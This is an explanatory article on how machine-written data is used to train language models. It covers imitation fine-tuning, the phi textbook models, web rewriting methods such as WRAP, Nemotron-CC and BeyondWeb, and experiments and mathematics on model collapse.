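After 20 million tokens, the student model had fully learned the tone and made about 70% of the possible gain in word overlap. One would expect this from fine-tuning. Nearly every example has the same confident tone and tidy layout, so the student sees them tens of thousands of times, while a particular fact may appear once or not at all. LLaMA had learned its facts from about a trillion tokens of pretraining, more than 6,000 times as much text as the largest imitation set.

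Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly draws out knowledge a model already has. A stronger version of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that a small set of good examples is therefore enough to turn a model into an assistant. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) lists this hypothesis as one side of a continuing disagreement about how much fine-tuning data a model needs.

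On this view, training a student model on answers from a more knowledgeable teacher can even do harm. Suppose the training set gives "Dodoma" as the capital of Tanzania, a fact the student hasn't already learned. The student may memorise that answer, but it also learns to respond to such questions by confidently naming a city, even for countries whose capitals it hasn't learned. Gudibande and colleagues took this argument from John Schulman, then at OpenAI, and others. They didn't test it separately, but it would help explain why Alpaca made up more than its teacher did.

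Raters can judge an answer's fluency and organisation more easily than its accuracy, which takes time and often expertise to check. In one case the researchers asked ChatGPT and their best student model how one reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another. Both wrote an opening paragraph, a numbered list and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct while the student's was wrong throughout.

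GPT-4 can also miss factual errors when it judges answers. The Vicuna team studied GPT-4 as a judge in a follow-up paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which begins with a question about how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. Asked for three examples, untuned LLaMA repeated that the money supply would increase. Vicuna gave three separate examples, and GPT-4 praised the answer as relevant and accurate. But Vicuna's first example was that interest rates on mortgages and car loans may go up, when buying bonds normally pushes interest rates down.

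Zheng and colleagues also measured some of GPT-4's weaknesses as a judge. In 20 judgements of answers to mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times, but only three times when given a reference solution. The researchers also tested whether padding swayed the judges, by lengthening 23 answers with a list repeated in different words. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 9% of cases, compared with 91% for both GPT-3.5 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude.

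GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That makes it a good substitute for asking people which answer they prefer, but its preference is much weaker evidence that the answer is true.

Still, the students learned more than style. Zheng and colleagues saw the same gap and concluded nearly the opposite, that benchmarks such as MMLU miss much of what makes an assistant useful. Untuned LLaMA may answer an exam question correctly and still be unable to hold a conversation about it. The students gained the ability to follow instructions. They also produced less toxic text than their base models, because they picked up ChatGPT's careful manner along with its lists. A developer with a strong base model could get all this without paying people to write examples.

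### Narrow tasks

Imitation worked much better when the developer wanted only one skill. For Natural Questions, Gudibande and colleagues showed ChatGPT a few sample questions and answers at a time and had it write 6,000 more in the same style. For summarising, they collected ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages and tested the models trained on them on news articles. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly and, for summaries, a score for word overlap with a reference summary.

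| Training data | Questions, 7 billion parameters | Questions, 13 billion | Summaries, 7 billion | Summaries, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 | 22.1 | 27.3 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| ChatGPT's answers for this task only | 22 | 27 | 29.2 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 31 | 39.9 | 39.9 |

The larger student model closed nearly two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT on factual questions and half of the gap on summaries. The smaller student's summaries were almost as good after training on broad conversations as after training on narrow data.

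The larger student probably learned most of the extra answers during LLaMA's original training, and learned from the 6,000 short questions mainly how to produce them in the expected form. The drop after broad training may also be partly a matter of form. The benchmark counts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly, and a student trained on conversations tends to give longer answers even when the prompt asks for one or two words. The researchers suspected a conflict between the conversational training and the style of the benchmarks. The falling scores therefore probably overstate how much knowledge the students lost, but a formatting problem would not explain why they failed to improve at mathematics and programming.

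More data may also help more than this experiment suggested. Zheng and colleagues found, as in the earlier study, that training on a small set of conversations taught a model the preferred style but barely changed its MMLU score. They also found that training on more ShareGPT data did raise the score. The two groups used different training settings, and Gudibande and colleagues made only one pass through their data.

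### Orca and longer explanations

Gudibande and colleagues thought that broad imitation might work with an enormous and far more varied set of examples, though they doubted that anyone would find it worthwhile. A Microsoft team took up the idea within weeks. In *Orca*, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier student models had done badly partly because their teachers' answers were too short to show the reasoning behind them.

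The team took questions from FLAN, a large public collection of language tasks, and added instructions for the teacher model to explain its answers, for example by thinking step by step. ChatGPT answered five million of these questions and GPT-4 answered one million. The student, a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, was trained first on ChatGPT's explanations and then on GPT-4's. Its training set had more than 100 times as many examples as Alpaca's.

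Orca scored about 50% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems with checkable answers, chosen because earlier models had struggled with them. ChatGPT scored 49%, and Vicuna, built on the same base model as Orca, scored 23%. That was less than half of ChatGPT's score, although GPT-4 had earlier rated Vicuna at 92% of ChatGPT's quality. On AGIEval, which uses questions from university and law-school entrance exams, Orca scored about 42%, Vicuna 29% and ChatGPT 47%.

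Orca's performance overturned the broadest reading of the 2023 result, that imitation can pass on only style. With an unchanged base model, Orca had caught up with ChatGPT, one of its teachers, on the hard reasoning problems in BIG-Bench Hard. It was still well behind its other teacher, GPT-4, which scored 67%. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the explanations, because Orca also had far more data than its predecessors and a different mix of tasks. Many FLAN tasks look like benchmark questions, so part of Orca's improvement may be the narrow kind of imitation that Gudibande and colleagues had already found to work, repeated over a great many tasks.

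The same group soon questioned whether a small model should copy a large one's approach. GPT-4 can answer some difficult questions directly, while a small model may need to work through them in steps. For *Orca 2* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2023), the team chose a suitable strategy for each type of task, wrote detailed instructions that made GPT-4 follow it, and then deleted those instructions from the training examples. The small model saw the question and GPT-4's answer, and had to learn when to reason step by step and when to answer directly. The team produced about 817,000 new examples this way and combined them with the original Orca data.

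The 13-billion-parameter Orca 2 got 59% right on GSM8K. Meta's chat version of the same base model, LLaMA 2, got 25%, and the 70-billion-parameter chat version got 52%. ChatGPT scored 79% and GPT-4 86%. On AGIEval, Orca 2 scored 50% and GPT-4 70%. Both scored about 83% on RACE, a reading test that supplies the passage containing the answer. This fits the account that fine-tuning helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. A small model could do about as well as its teacher when the text supplied the facts, but it could not fill in everything it had missed in pretraining.

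### Whether the teacher sets a ceiling

Later evidence from Nvidia contradicted another conclusion from *The False Promise*, in which Gudibande and colleagues had written that a teacher model's abilities roughly set an upper limit for its students. According to Interconnects' *Frontiers in synthetic data*, from mid-2024, Nvidia found while building its Nemotron models that a newly trained student could significantly surpass the model that had written its training data, once developers improved the base model and the data.

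A student model can outperform its teacher if the developer filters the teacher's output. Suppose a teacher solves 60% of a set of problems and the developer can recognise the correct solutions. Training on only those solutions gives the student better examples than the teacher's average work. Nvidia used a separate model to score dialogues and discarded those below a threshold. Alpaca's developers had removed duplicate instructions but not checked whether the answers were right.

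Filtering cannot help much when the teacher almost never succeeds. In 2024 the best models wrote good emails and summaries, and according to Interconnects those skills were easy to pass on. The same models still failed badly at code for moderately popular software libraries, so copying them there would take much more effort. Another problem was that many public datasets "created with GPT-4" came from an early version of the model, which had since fallen more than 100 points behind GPT-4o on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. Regenerating the answers with a newer model could have made a large difference.

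The limits that Gudibande and colleagues measured therefore applied to a particular method, training a small model briefly on unfiltered conversations. Later developers changed each part of that method. Some trained student models on much longer reasoning traces. Others, beginning with Microsoft and its phi models, used machine-written text in pretraining, where a model gets most of its knowledge.

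## 2023 and 2024: Pretraining on machine-written textbooks and rewritten web pages

Developers make machine-written text for pretraining in two ways. They can prompt a strong model to write new text, such as a textbook chapter on a given topic, from its own knowledge. Or they can have a smaller model restate an existing web page, so that the knowledge comes from the page. Microsoft's phi models made the first method famous in 2023, but rewriting turned out to be cheaper and easier to scale.

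### phi-1: A coding model trained on textbooks

Models usually learn to program from code people have put online. Much of it is configuration or depends on other files, and the interesting parts are often buried in poorly documented functions. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that a model would struggle to learn programming this way, just as a person would.

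The phi-1 model has 1.3 billion parameters and writes short Python programs. Most of its training text was code written by people. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples of this code for their value to a beginner, and a classifier trained on those ratings picked 6 billion tokens out of 35 billion. GPT-3.5 then wrote just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. The researchers pretrained phi-1 for about eight passes over the selected code and the textbooks, then fine-tuned it on the exercises.

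The hard part was getting enough variety. A model asked repeatedly for a textbook chapter tends to write much the same chapter each time. The team therefore set a topic and an audience for each textbook passage, and a function name for each exercise. The idea came from TinyStories, an earlier project in which every prompt for a children's story contained random words that the story had to use.

phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, the test of short programs. GPT-3.5, its teacher, solved 47% and GPT-4 solved 67%. StarCoder, an open model 12 times larger and trained on a trillion tokens, managed about 41% at best. The textbooks did less of the work than the paper's title suggests, though. In a version with 350 million parameters, choosing better human code raised the score from 12% to 18%, adding the textbooks raised it to 20%, and fine-tuning on the exercises raised it to 45%.

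This raised the suspicion that the exercises contained problems from the test. The team searched the exercises for code resembling HumanEval's and found close matches for 71 of its 164 problems. phi-1 solved 58 of those 71, and StarCoder solved 41. On the other 93, phi-1 solved 25 and StarCoder solved 27, so phi-1's entire lead came from problems that resembled its exercises.

However, phi-1 hadn't simply memorised answers. When the team deleted the 42,500 exercises closest to the test problems and retrained the model, it still scored 50.6%. After they deleted 40% of the exercises, it scored 45%, still ahead of StarCoder. Practice on the same type of short problem probably explains most of the lead. The team also wrote 50 deliberately odd problems and had GPT-4 grade the solutions. phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. The paper calls phi-1's score significantly higher, but a one-point gap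 on 50 problems can't support that claim. It is still impressive that such a small model matched StarCoder.

### phi-1.5 and phi-4

In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) applied the method to common sense and general knowledge, training phi-1.5, a model the same size as phi-1. They chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like passages, adding samples of web text to the prompts for variety. With a million tokens per topic, or about seven books, such a collection could easily become repetitive.

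The researchers also trained a model of the same size on filtered web text alone. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, phi-1.5 scored 44% and the web-only model 33%. Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 43%. The textbook data helped most with step-by-step problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, phi-1.5 scored 40% by writing short programs, compared with under 3% for the web-only model and 15% for Llama 2. But phi-1.5 scored lower than Llama 2 on MMLU, 38% to 45%, and no better than the web-only model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene.

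Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, extended the method. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 types of machine-written dataset, each with its own prompts and seeds. A seed is a piece of existing material, such as a passage from a web page, book or code library, that a model uses as a starting point. The model might turn the passage into an exercise, answer it, criticise the answer and then revise it. For some programming tasks, the team started with human-written code and had a model describe the task it performs. They kept the description and code only if code regenerated from the description closely matched the original.

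| | phi-1 | phi-1.5 | phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2023 | September 2023 | December 2024 |
| Parameters | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 14 billion |
| Distinct training tokens | 7 billion | 30 billion | about 3.3 trillion |
| Tokens processed in pretraining | 50 billion | 150 billion | about 10 trillion |
| Machine-written share of pretraining | about a seventh | over 80% | at least 55% |
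| Main teacher | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, according to DatologyAI | GPT-4o |

The information on phi-1.5's teacher comes from *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025) by DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation.

Abdin and colleagues argue that machine-written text can be easier to learn from than human text. A person writing up a mathematics problem may put the answer first, so a model trained on that page has to predict the answer before seeing the working. A teacher model generates text from left to right, so each token follows from the ones before it.

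Phi-4 trained on the largest part of its machine-written text, 290 billion tokens, almost 14 times. By the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to human text, those 4 trillion tokens of training would help about as much as 2.8 trillion fresh ones. In the phi-4 team's smaller trials, models scored higher on MMLU after 12 passes over the machine-written text than after four passes plus enough fresh web pages to make up the difference.

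### How phi-4 beat its teacher on some tests

The table compares phi-4 with Qwen 2.5, an open model of about the same size from Alibaba, and with GPT-4o. All figures are percentages.

| Test | phi-4 | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1 | 42.9 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 80.4 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 84.8 | 79.9 | 88.1 |
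| HumanEval (short programs) | 82.6 | 72.1 | 90.6 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 63.0 | 78.7 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 3.0 | 5.4 | 39.4 |
| PhiBench (Microsoft's own questions) | 56.2 | 49.8 | 72.4 |

phi-4 could pass GPT-4o on GPQA and MATH partly because it trained on better answers than a teacher model usually gives. The team gathered tens of millions of questions and solutions written by people, but many of the solutions were wrong or missing. For such questions they had a model answer several times and treated the most common answer as correct. If a teacher gets a question right 60% of the time, the most common of 15 independent answers will be right at least 79% of the time. Voting doesn't help when the teacher usually makes the same mistake, but the team also dropped questions on which the answers were all over the place. They checked machine-written programs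 by running them.

After fine-tuning, the team trained phi-4 with direct preference optimisation, which shows a model a better and a worse response and raises the probability of the better one. In the first round, they looked for single tokens that decided whether a solution succeeded. They sampled many continuations from different points in a solution, checked the final answers, and found where the success rate jumped or fell. The worse token often wasn't a mistake. In one equation, two ways of clearing the fractions were equally valid, but the model reached the right answer more often with one, so the team trained it to prefer that one. In the second round, GPT-4o judged pairs of answers from itself, another GPT-4 model and phi-4.

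Before these two rounds of preference training, phi-4 trailed GPT-4o on GPQA, a science benchmark, with 47.3%, but already led it on MATH, with 77.1%. Its later lead in science therefore came from the preference training, which partly involved learning from checked attempts rather than imitating a teacher.

Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the mathematics result, because phi-4 also scored higher than much larger models on the American school mathematics competitions of November 2024, which took place after the team had collected all the training data. phi-4 did better than its teacher, GPT-4o, at exam-style science and mathematics, but not in general. It scored 16 points lower than GPT-4o on PhiBench, even though the team had written those questions and used them to tune phi-4, which should have worked in its favour.

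### The facts that textbooks leave out

phi-4's score on SimpleQA looks disastrous, but it exaggerates the problem. All the models of this size did badly, and the team had trained phi-4 to decline questions it would probably get wrong, which lowered its score.

Two experimental models with 13 billion parameters provide a better test. Abdin and colleagues trained both without any original web pages and compared them with phi-3-medium, phi-4's predecessor, which had trained on web and machine-written text. The model trained only on machine-written text scored 12 points higher than phi-3-medium on HumanEval but 15 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. The other model, whose training text was half rewritten web pages, scored only 8 points lower on TriviaQA. Textbooks explain the main ideas of a subject, but the web also holds millions of minor facts that nobody would think to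 request in a prompt. The final phi-4 mixture included some original web pages largely for this reason.

phi-4 also often failed to follow exact formatting instructions on IFEval, and the team said they had not emphasised that skill when they generated the data. A developer who generates training text from scratch has to anticipate what the model will need.

### Cosmopedia, the open version

Microsoft released phi-1 and phi-1.5 but did not publish some details of how it generated their training text. In early 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts many open models and datasets, tried to reproduce the method with a dataset called Cosmopedia. It used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, to generate 25 billion tokens of textbooks, blog posts and stories. This took more than 10,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, according to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms,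 an index of open-source software. One of the dataset's creators wrote on Hugging Face that the prompts mattered most, and that the team had varied the seeds, formats and audiences to cover many topics with few duplicates.

A model with about a billion parameters trained on Cosmopedia beat TinyLlama, an open model of similar size, on four tests including MMLU, but fell short of Microsoft's phi-1.5. The Cosmopedia model's page on Hugging Face suggests that Microsoft's training text was better, perhaps because of the model that generated it, the choice of topics or the prompts. Nobody outside Microsoft could tell which without access to the company's data.

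A cheaper method later came close to Cosmopedia. DatologyAI trained small models on 10 billion tokens of good web pages and 10 billion from a source that varied. The models averaged 47.1% on 14 tests when the second source was Cosmopedia, 46.7% when it was plain summaries of the same web pages by an 8-billion-parameter model, and 45.5% when it was the web pages repeated. Much of what Cosmopedia added was apparently a denser version of existing web content. Work on synthetic textbooks has continued, and *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) found that organising them at the level of the whole book improves them, although the researchers trained each model only once.

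### WRAP: The same web page in another style

In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) proposed WRAP, a method that keeps the knowledge in web pages and changes only the form. They started with C4, a cleaned portion of Common Crawl with about 170 billion tokens, and cut its pages into passages of at most 300 tokens, because the rewriting model tended to drop information from longer ones. Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, then rewrote each passage. The researchers tried four styles: language simple enough for a toddler, prose like Wikipedia's, terse and difficult prose, and questions with answers. They mixed the rewritten text with the originals in equal parts.

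A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on half of C4 averaged 47.4% on eight tests of general understanding and 43.1% on five tests of specialised knowledge. Training on all of C4 gave 47.3% and 43.5%, so doubling the web text made almost no difference. Training on the original half plus question-and-answer versions of it gave 49.4% and 45.5%. The researchers estimate that WRAP reaches a given level of performance with about a third of the compute, not counting the compute used for rewriting.

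When the researchers swapped words for synonyms or deleted some at random, the models did significantly worse than with WRAP, so varied wording alone does not explain the gain. Models also still needed the original text. Those trained only on rewritten text were worse at predicting several kinds of human writing, because the rewriter had removed the typing errors, odd symbols and leftover web formatting found in real pages.

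### What a student learns from both versions

Here is an invented forum post about repointing (replacing the mortar between bricks), along with the kind of question-and-answer version a rewriting model produces.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Web page | DONT repoint old brick with cement!! did our 1890s wall w/ portland, 2 winters later the faces were popping off. mason says its harder than the brick + wont let damp out thru the joints so it freezes in the brick. raked it all out, redid in lime |
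| Questions and answers | Why can cement mortar damage an old brick wall? Cement is harder than old brick and stops damp from escaping through the joints. The damp then freezes inside the bricks and breaks off their faces. Which mortar is safer? Lime mortar. |

In the original post, the student model has to predict "lime" at the end of a story about a ruined wall. It may learn the connection and still not produce the word when someone asks which mortar to buy. Abdin and colleagues point out that if a fact appears only on web forums, a model will assign it a low probability in a chat. The rewritten version trains the student to predict the answer directly after a clear question, which is how people will ask.

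The original is still useful. The rewritten version left out that the damage took two winters and that the owner had to remove all the cement. The student also learns from the original how to understand people who type like this.

The placement of the questions may also matter. WRAP samples original and rewritten passages separately, so a student model will often have to recall the fact to answer. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset puts the questions directly after their source passage, which probably gives the student more practice at finding an answer in a text.

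### Nemotron-CC: Rewriting at the scale of the web

Before Nemotron-CC, the best open web datasets discarded about 90% of the available text. That leaves enough text for a short training run but too little for one of 15 trillion tokens. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) tried to keep more of the web without lowering the quality. They worked in five steps.

1. They extracted the English text from 99 snapshots of Common Crawl and removed duplicates, which left 4.4 trillion tokens.
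2. Three classifiers scored every page, and each page kept its highest score. Different classifiers recognise different kinds of good page. In one comparison, two of them agreed on only 10% of the pages that either rated highly.
3. The team sorted the pages into five quality levels, after continuing the training of a partly trained model on each group of pages to see how much it helped.
4. Mistral NeMo, an open model with 12 billion parameters, rewrote the worst pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and clutter.
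5. The same model turned the best pages into five kinds of text, namely Wikipedia-style articles, varied questions and answers, condensed passages, extracted knowledge, and lists of key facts.

The fifth step turned 451 billion tokens of good web text into another 1.5 trillion. The finished dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are rewritten. The team did not rewrite the middle levels, which held most of the text, because it lacked time.

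After training on 1 trillion tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.0% on MMLU with the highest-quality part of Nemotron-CC and 53.4% with DCLM, a leading open dataset. Another model of this size was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly half of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3% on MMLU, against 65.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size and training length, but its average over ten tests was only half a point higher.

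Those gains combine better selection with rewriting. Rewriting had a smaller effect when measured separately. Rewriting the worst pages raised the average score from 52.5% to 54.0%. In another comparison, a model trained on the best pages eight times scored 55.8%, while a model trained on them four times along with rewritten versions scored 56.7%. This fits the finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that text loses value after about four passes, and it suggests that training on a new version of a page helps somewhat more than a fifth pass over the original.

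The team did not check whether the rewritten text was accurate. After they rewrote the worst pages, the MMLU score fell by about a point, and they suspected that the rewriter had introduced errors.

### BeyondWeb

DatologyAI refined the approach in 2025 with BeyondWeb, which rewrites well-chosen web pages in many formats and styles that the company has described only in general terms. Pratyush Maini, who led the work on WRAP, was one of BeyondWeb's two core researchers. The team compared five sources of training text. In all but the first, 60% of the training tokens came from RedPajama, a lightly filtered open web dataset, and 40% were machine-written. The table gives average scores on 14 tests, in percent.

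| Machine-written part | 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens | 8 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| WRAP, questions and answers | 52.5 | 55.3 | 58.4 |
| Cosmopedia | 52.2 | 55.8 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-CC, from its best pages | 54.3 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

With BeyondWeb, the largest model needed 23 billion tokens to match what RedPajama alone achieved with 180 billion, a 7.7-fold speed-up. The speed-up over Nemotron-CC's rewritten text was 2.7-fold. Neither figure includes the compute used to generate the text, and DatologyAI has an interest in a favourable result.

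BeyondWeb and Nemotron-CC also started from better pages than WRAP did in this test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewriting method. In a smaller experiment, however, the choice of pages mattered less than the rewriting. A baseline model trained half on good web pages and half on ordinary ones scored 45.6%. Rewriting the ordinary pages raised the score to 48.6%, and replacing them instead with rewritten versions of the good pages raised it to 49.2%.

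Relative to RedPajama, the scores for WRAP's questions and for Cosmopedia improved early and then levelled off, while BeyondWeb's lead kept growing. DatologyAI attributes this to BeyondWeb's greater variety, which is plausible, but repetition may also have held Cosmopedia back. Cosmopedia has only about 27 billion tokens, so the smallest model must have gone through it roughly 15 times.

### Why rewriting is cheaper and more varied

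A model must know a subject to write a good textbook chapter about it, but restating a web page is much easier because the page already contains the facts. DatologyAI found that text rewritten by a 3-billion-parameter model was almost as useful as text rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter one, with scores of 48.8% and 49.2%. Among four models from different developers, the best rewriter scored lowest on general tests.

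But rewriting takes a lot of compute. Maini and colleagues estimated that rewriting 85 billion tokens took 25,000 hours on A100 chips, while training a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 30,000. A threefold training speed-up would save 20,000 of those hours, slightly less than the rewriting took. However, a smaller rewriter, with 1.8 billion parameters, was three times as fast and gave comparable results, and developers can reuse the text for many models. *RePro* (2025) made a stricter comparison between a model given rewritten text and one that used the same total compute, with extra training on the best original pages in place of rewriting. The model given rewritten text did better in all five task categories.

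Rewriting also makes variety easier to achieve, because each page serves as a different prompt. The phi-1.5 team had to choose 20,000 topics, whereas a billion web pages provide a billion starting points, including subjects that no developer would have thought of. The style can still become monotonous, so Nemotron-CC and BeyondWeb use several formats.

However, rewriting depends on human text and adds little knowledge of its own. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, among others, have since measured how much rewritten text a training mixture should contain (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*). A separate question is whether models degrade when they train on each other's output over several generations, an effect known as model collapse.

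### Whether the scores flatter these models

Most of the tests in these experiments consist of questions with short answers, so a model trained on text in that format may score higher without knowing more. Maini and colleagues found some evidence of this when they rewrote the same web pages in two styles and mixed each with the originals. On the specialised tests, the model trained with Wikipedia-style text scored 40.8% and the model trained with questions and answers scored 45.0%. Both had the same source material, so the form of the text must explain most of the gap. Most of the gap came from a single test of medical questions.

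DatologyAI tried to measure the effect of format without rewriting by increasing the share of naturally conversational web text, such as help forums and FAQs, from about 4% to 50% of the training data. The average score rose by only 0.9 points. In the company's other small experiments, rewriting added from 1.2 points (for plain summaries) to 4.9 points (for BeyondWeb). Format alone therefore probably doesn't explain the larger gains, although help forums resemble tests less than generated quizzes do.

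Predicting human-written text is a better check, because knowing how to answer quiz questions doesn't help. WRAP improved predictions on average across 21 kinds of writing, including scientific papers and online discussions, which suggests that the models had learned something beyond test format. The size of the improvement is unclear, because the paper's abstract reports a reduction in perplexity of more than 10%, while its main text reports 50%. The models trained with WRAP did slightly worse on C4, the ordinary web text that the method started from.

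## 2023 to 2026: Whether training on machine-written text degrades models

The phi and WRAP experiments passed text from one model to another once. Model collapse becomes a risk when each model generates the training text for the next, because small errors could build up. Models that collapse lose rare content first and later lose accuracy more generally. Concern about collapse spread in 2023, when people began publishing chatbot text on web pages that developers collect for pretraining.

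### Nine generations of copies

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this question and published it in Nature in 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter Meta model, on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The tuned model then took each block of 64 tokens and generated the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated the process up to generation 9.

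The team ran the chain five times and tested every model on real Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token, so lower is better. OPT-125m started at 115 and reached 34 after training on the real articles. Later generations that saw no real text scored 20 to 28 points worse. In another version, each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, and performance declined only slightly. Those models trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference. Even the worst models predicted Wikipedia much better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning.

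Rare content disappeared first. With each generation, the models wrote more text that the original model would have rated highly probable. They also began producing sequences that the original would almost never have produced, because each model had learned its predecessor's mistakes. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about architecture. Generation 5 produced a list of languages, and generation 9 a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The team tried penalising repeated phrases, but the penalty doubled the perplexity.

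### Why copying loses variety

A bell curve shows the basic mechanism. Suppose the data are people's heights, and the model consists of only an average and a variance, the usual measure of spread. Fit the model to n heights, draw n new heights from the fitted curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat. A sample varies slightly less around its own average than the curve it came from. With the standard maximum-likelihood fit, the expected variance after t rounds is

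(1 − 1/n)^t × the original variance

With n = 100, one round leaves 99% of the variance and 100 rounds leave 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Larger samples slow the loss.

| Samples per round | Variance left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The same arithmetic explains why rare items disappear first. If one person in 100 has a certain surname, there is a 37% chance that nobody in the next sample of 100 will have it. For a surname shared by one person in ten, the chance is only 0.003%. Once a name is missing, no later model in the chain can bring it back.

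Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance eventually falls to zero even if every fit corrects for the underestimate. The correction keeps the average variance across many chains constant, but random fluctuations still shrink the variance in a typical chain, because a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. For example, a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99% of the original variance.

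This kind of collapse is slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) found that a bell curve loses its spread after roughly n rounds, where n is the number of samples drawn in each round. It also found that the time to forget a word grows in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original corpus. A word that occurs a million times is therefore safe in practice, but a fact found on three web pages could disappear within a few rounds.

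The language models collapsed within nine generations, so something else must have sped up the process. One likely cause is that Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random. In the height example, this would be roughly like discarding the least typical 10% of every sample, which would leave less than 1% of the variance after ten rounds, however large the samples.

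### Keeping the old data

In the harsher version of the *Nature* experiment, each new dataset replaced the previous one, but new web pages don't replace old ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers add each generation's output to all the earlier data.

They ran experiments and then explained the results with a mathematical analysis of linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. Each model in the chain labels n data points for the next one, and each label contains random noise with variance σ². The first model, trained on real data, has an expected error of

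e₁ = σ²d / (n − d − 1)

If each new dataset replaces the last, the error of model number t is t × e₁, which grows without limit. If the data accumulates, the error is

e₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

and this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. The reason is that the data from round i makes up only a fraction 1/i of the training set when it arrives. Its noise therefore moves the fit by only 1/i as much, and adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error.

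Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might have helped them by itself. The researchers therefore considered a third case, in which the newest model generates a whole training set as large as the accumulated one. The table gives the error as a multiple of e₁.

| Training data | Tenth model | Hundredth model |
|---|---|---|
| Newest generation only, constant size | 10 | 100 |
| Newest generation only, growing size | 2.9 | 5.2 |
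| Everything so far, including the real data | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Larger synthetic datasets slow the growth in error, but only keeping the old data puts a limit on it.

In the experiments, the team trained chains of small language models on the 470 million tokens of children's stories in TinyStories. They started every model from scratch and trained it for one epoch. These are the losses on test stories:

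| Model | First model | Fourth, data accumulated | Fourth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| The same, with cautious sampling | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Replacement did far more damage with "cautious sampling", in which the models strongly favoured likely tokens when they wrote the next dataset. This supports the idea that beam search sped up the collapse in the Nature experiment. When the GPT-2 models' output replaced the data but each new dataset was larger than the last, the fourth model's loss was 2.18.

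Longer training may account for the fall in loss with accumulated data, because the fourth model trained on four times as much text as the first. The experiment was also an easy test of whether rare content survives, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in a deliberately simple style. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the damage, but the generated faces still lost details such as glasses.

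### How a small share of synthetic data can do harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They also studied linear regression, but trained a single model on a fixed mixture of real and synthetic data. When there is much more data than inputs, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

where p is the synthetic share of the data and c² measures how far the synthetic data is from the truth. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second doesn't depend on n at all.

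For example, with 100 inputs and both σ² and c² equal to 1, a million real data points bring the error down to 0.0001, and ten million bring it to 0.00001. If 1% of the data is synthetic, the error cannot fall below 0.0001, so increasing the data from one million to ten million points only reduces it from 0.0002 to 0.00011. If 10% is synthetic, the error cannot fall below 0.01, which 10,000 real data points would reach with no synthetic data.

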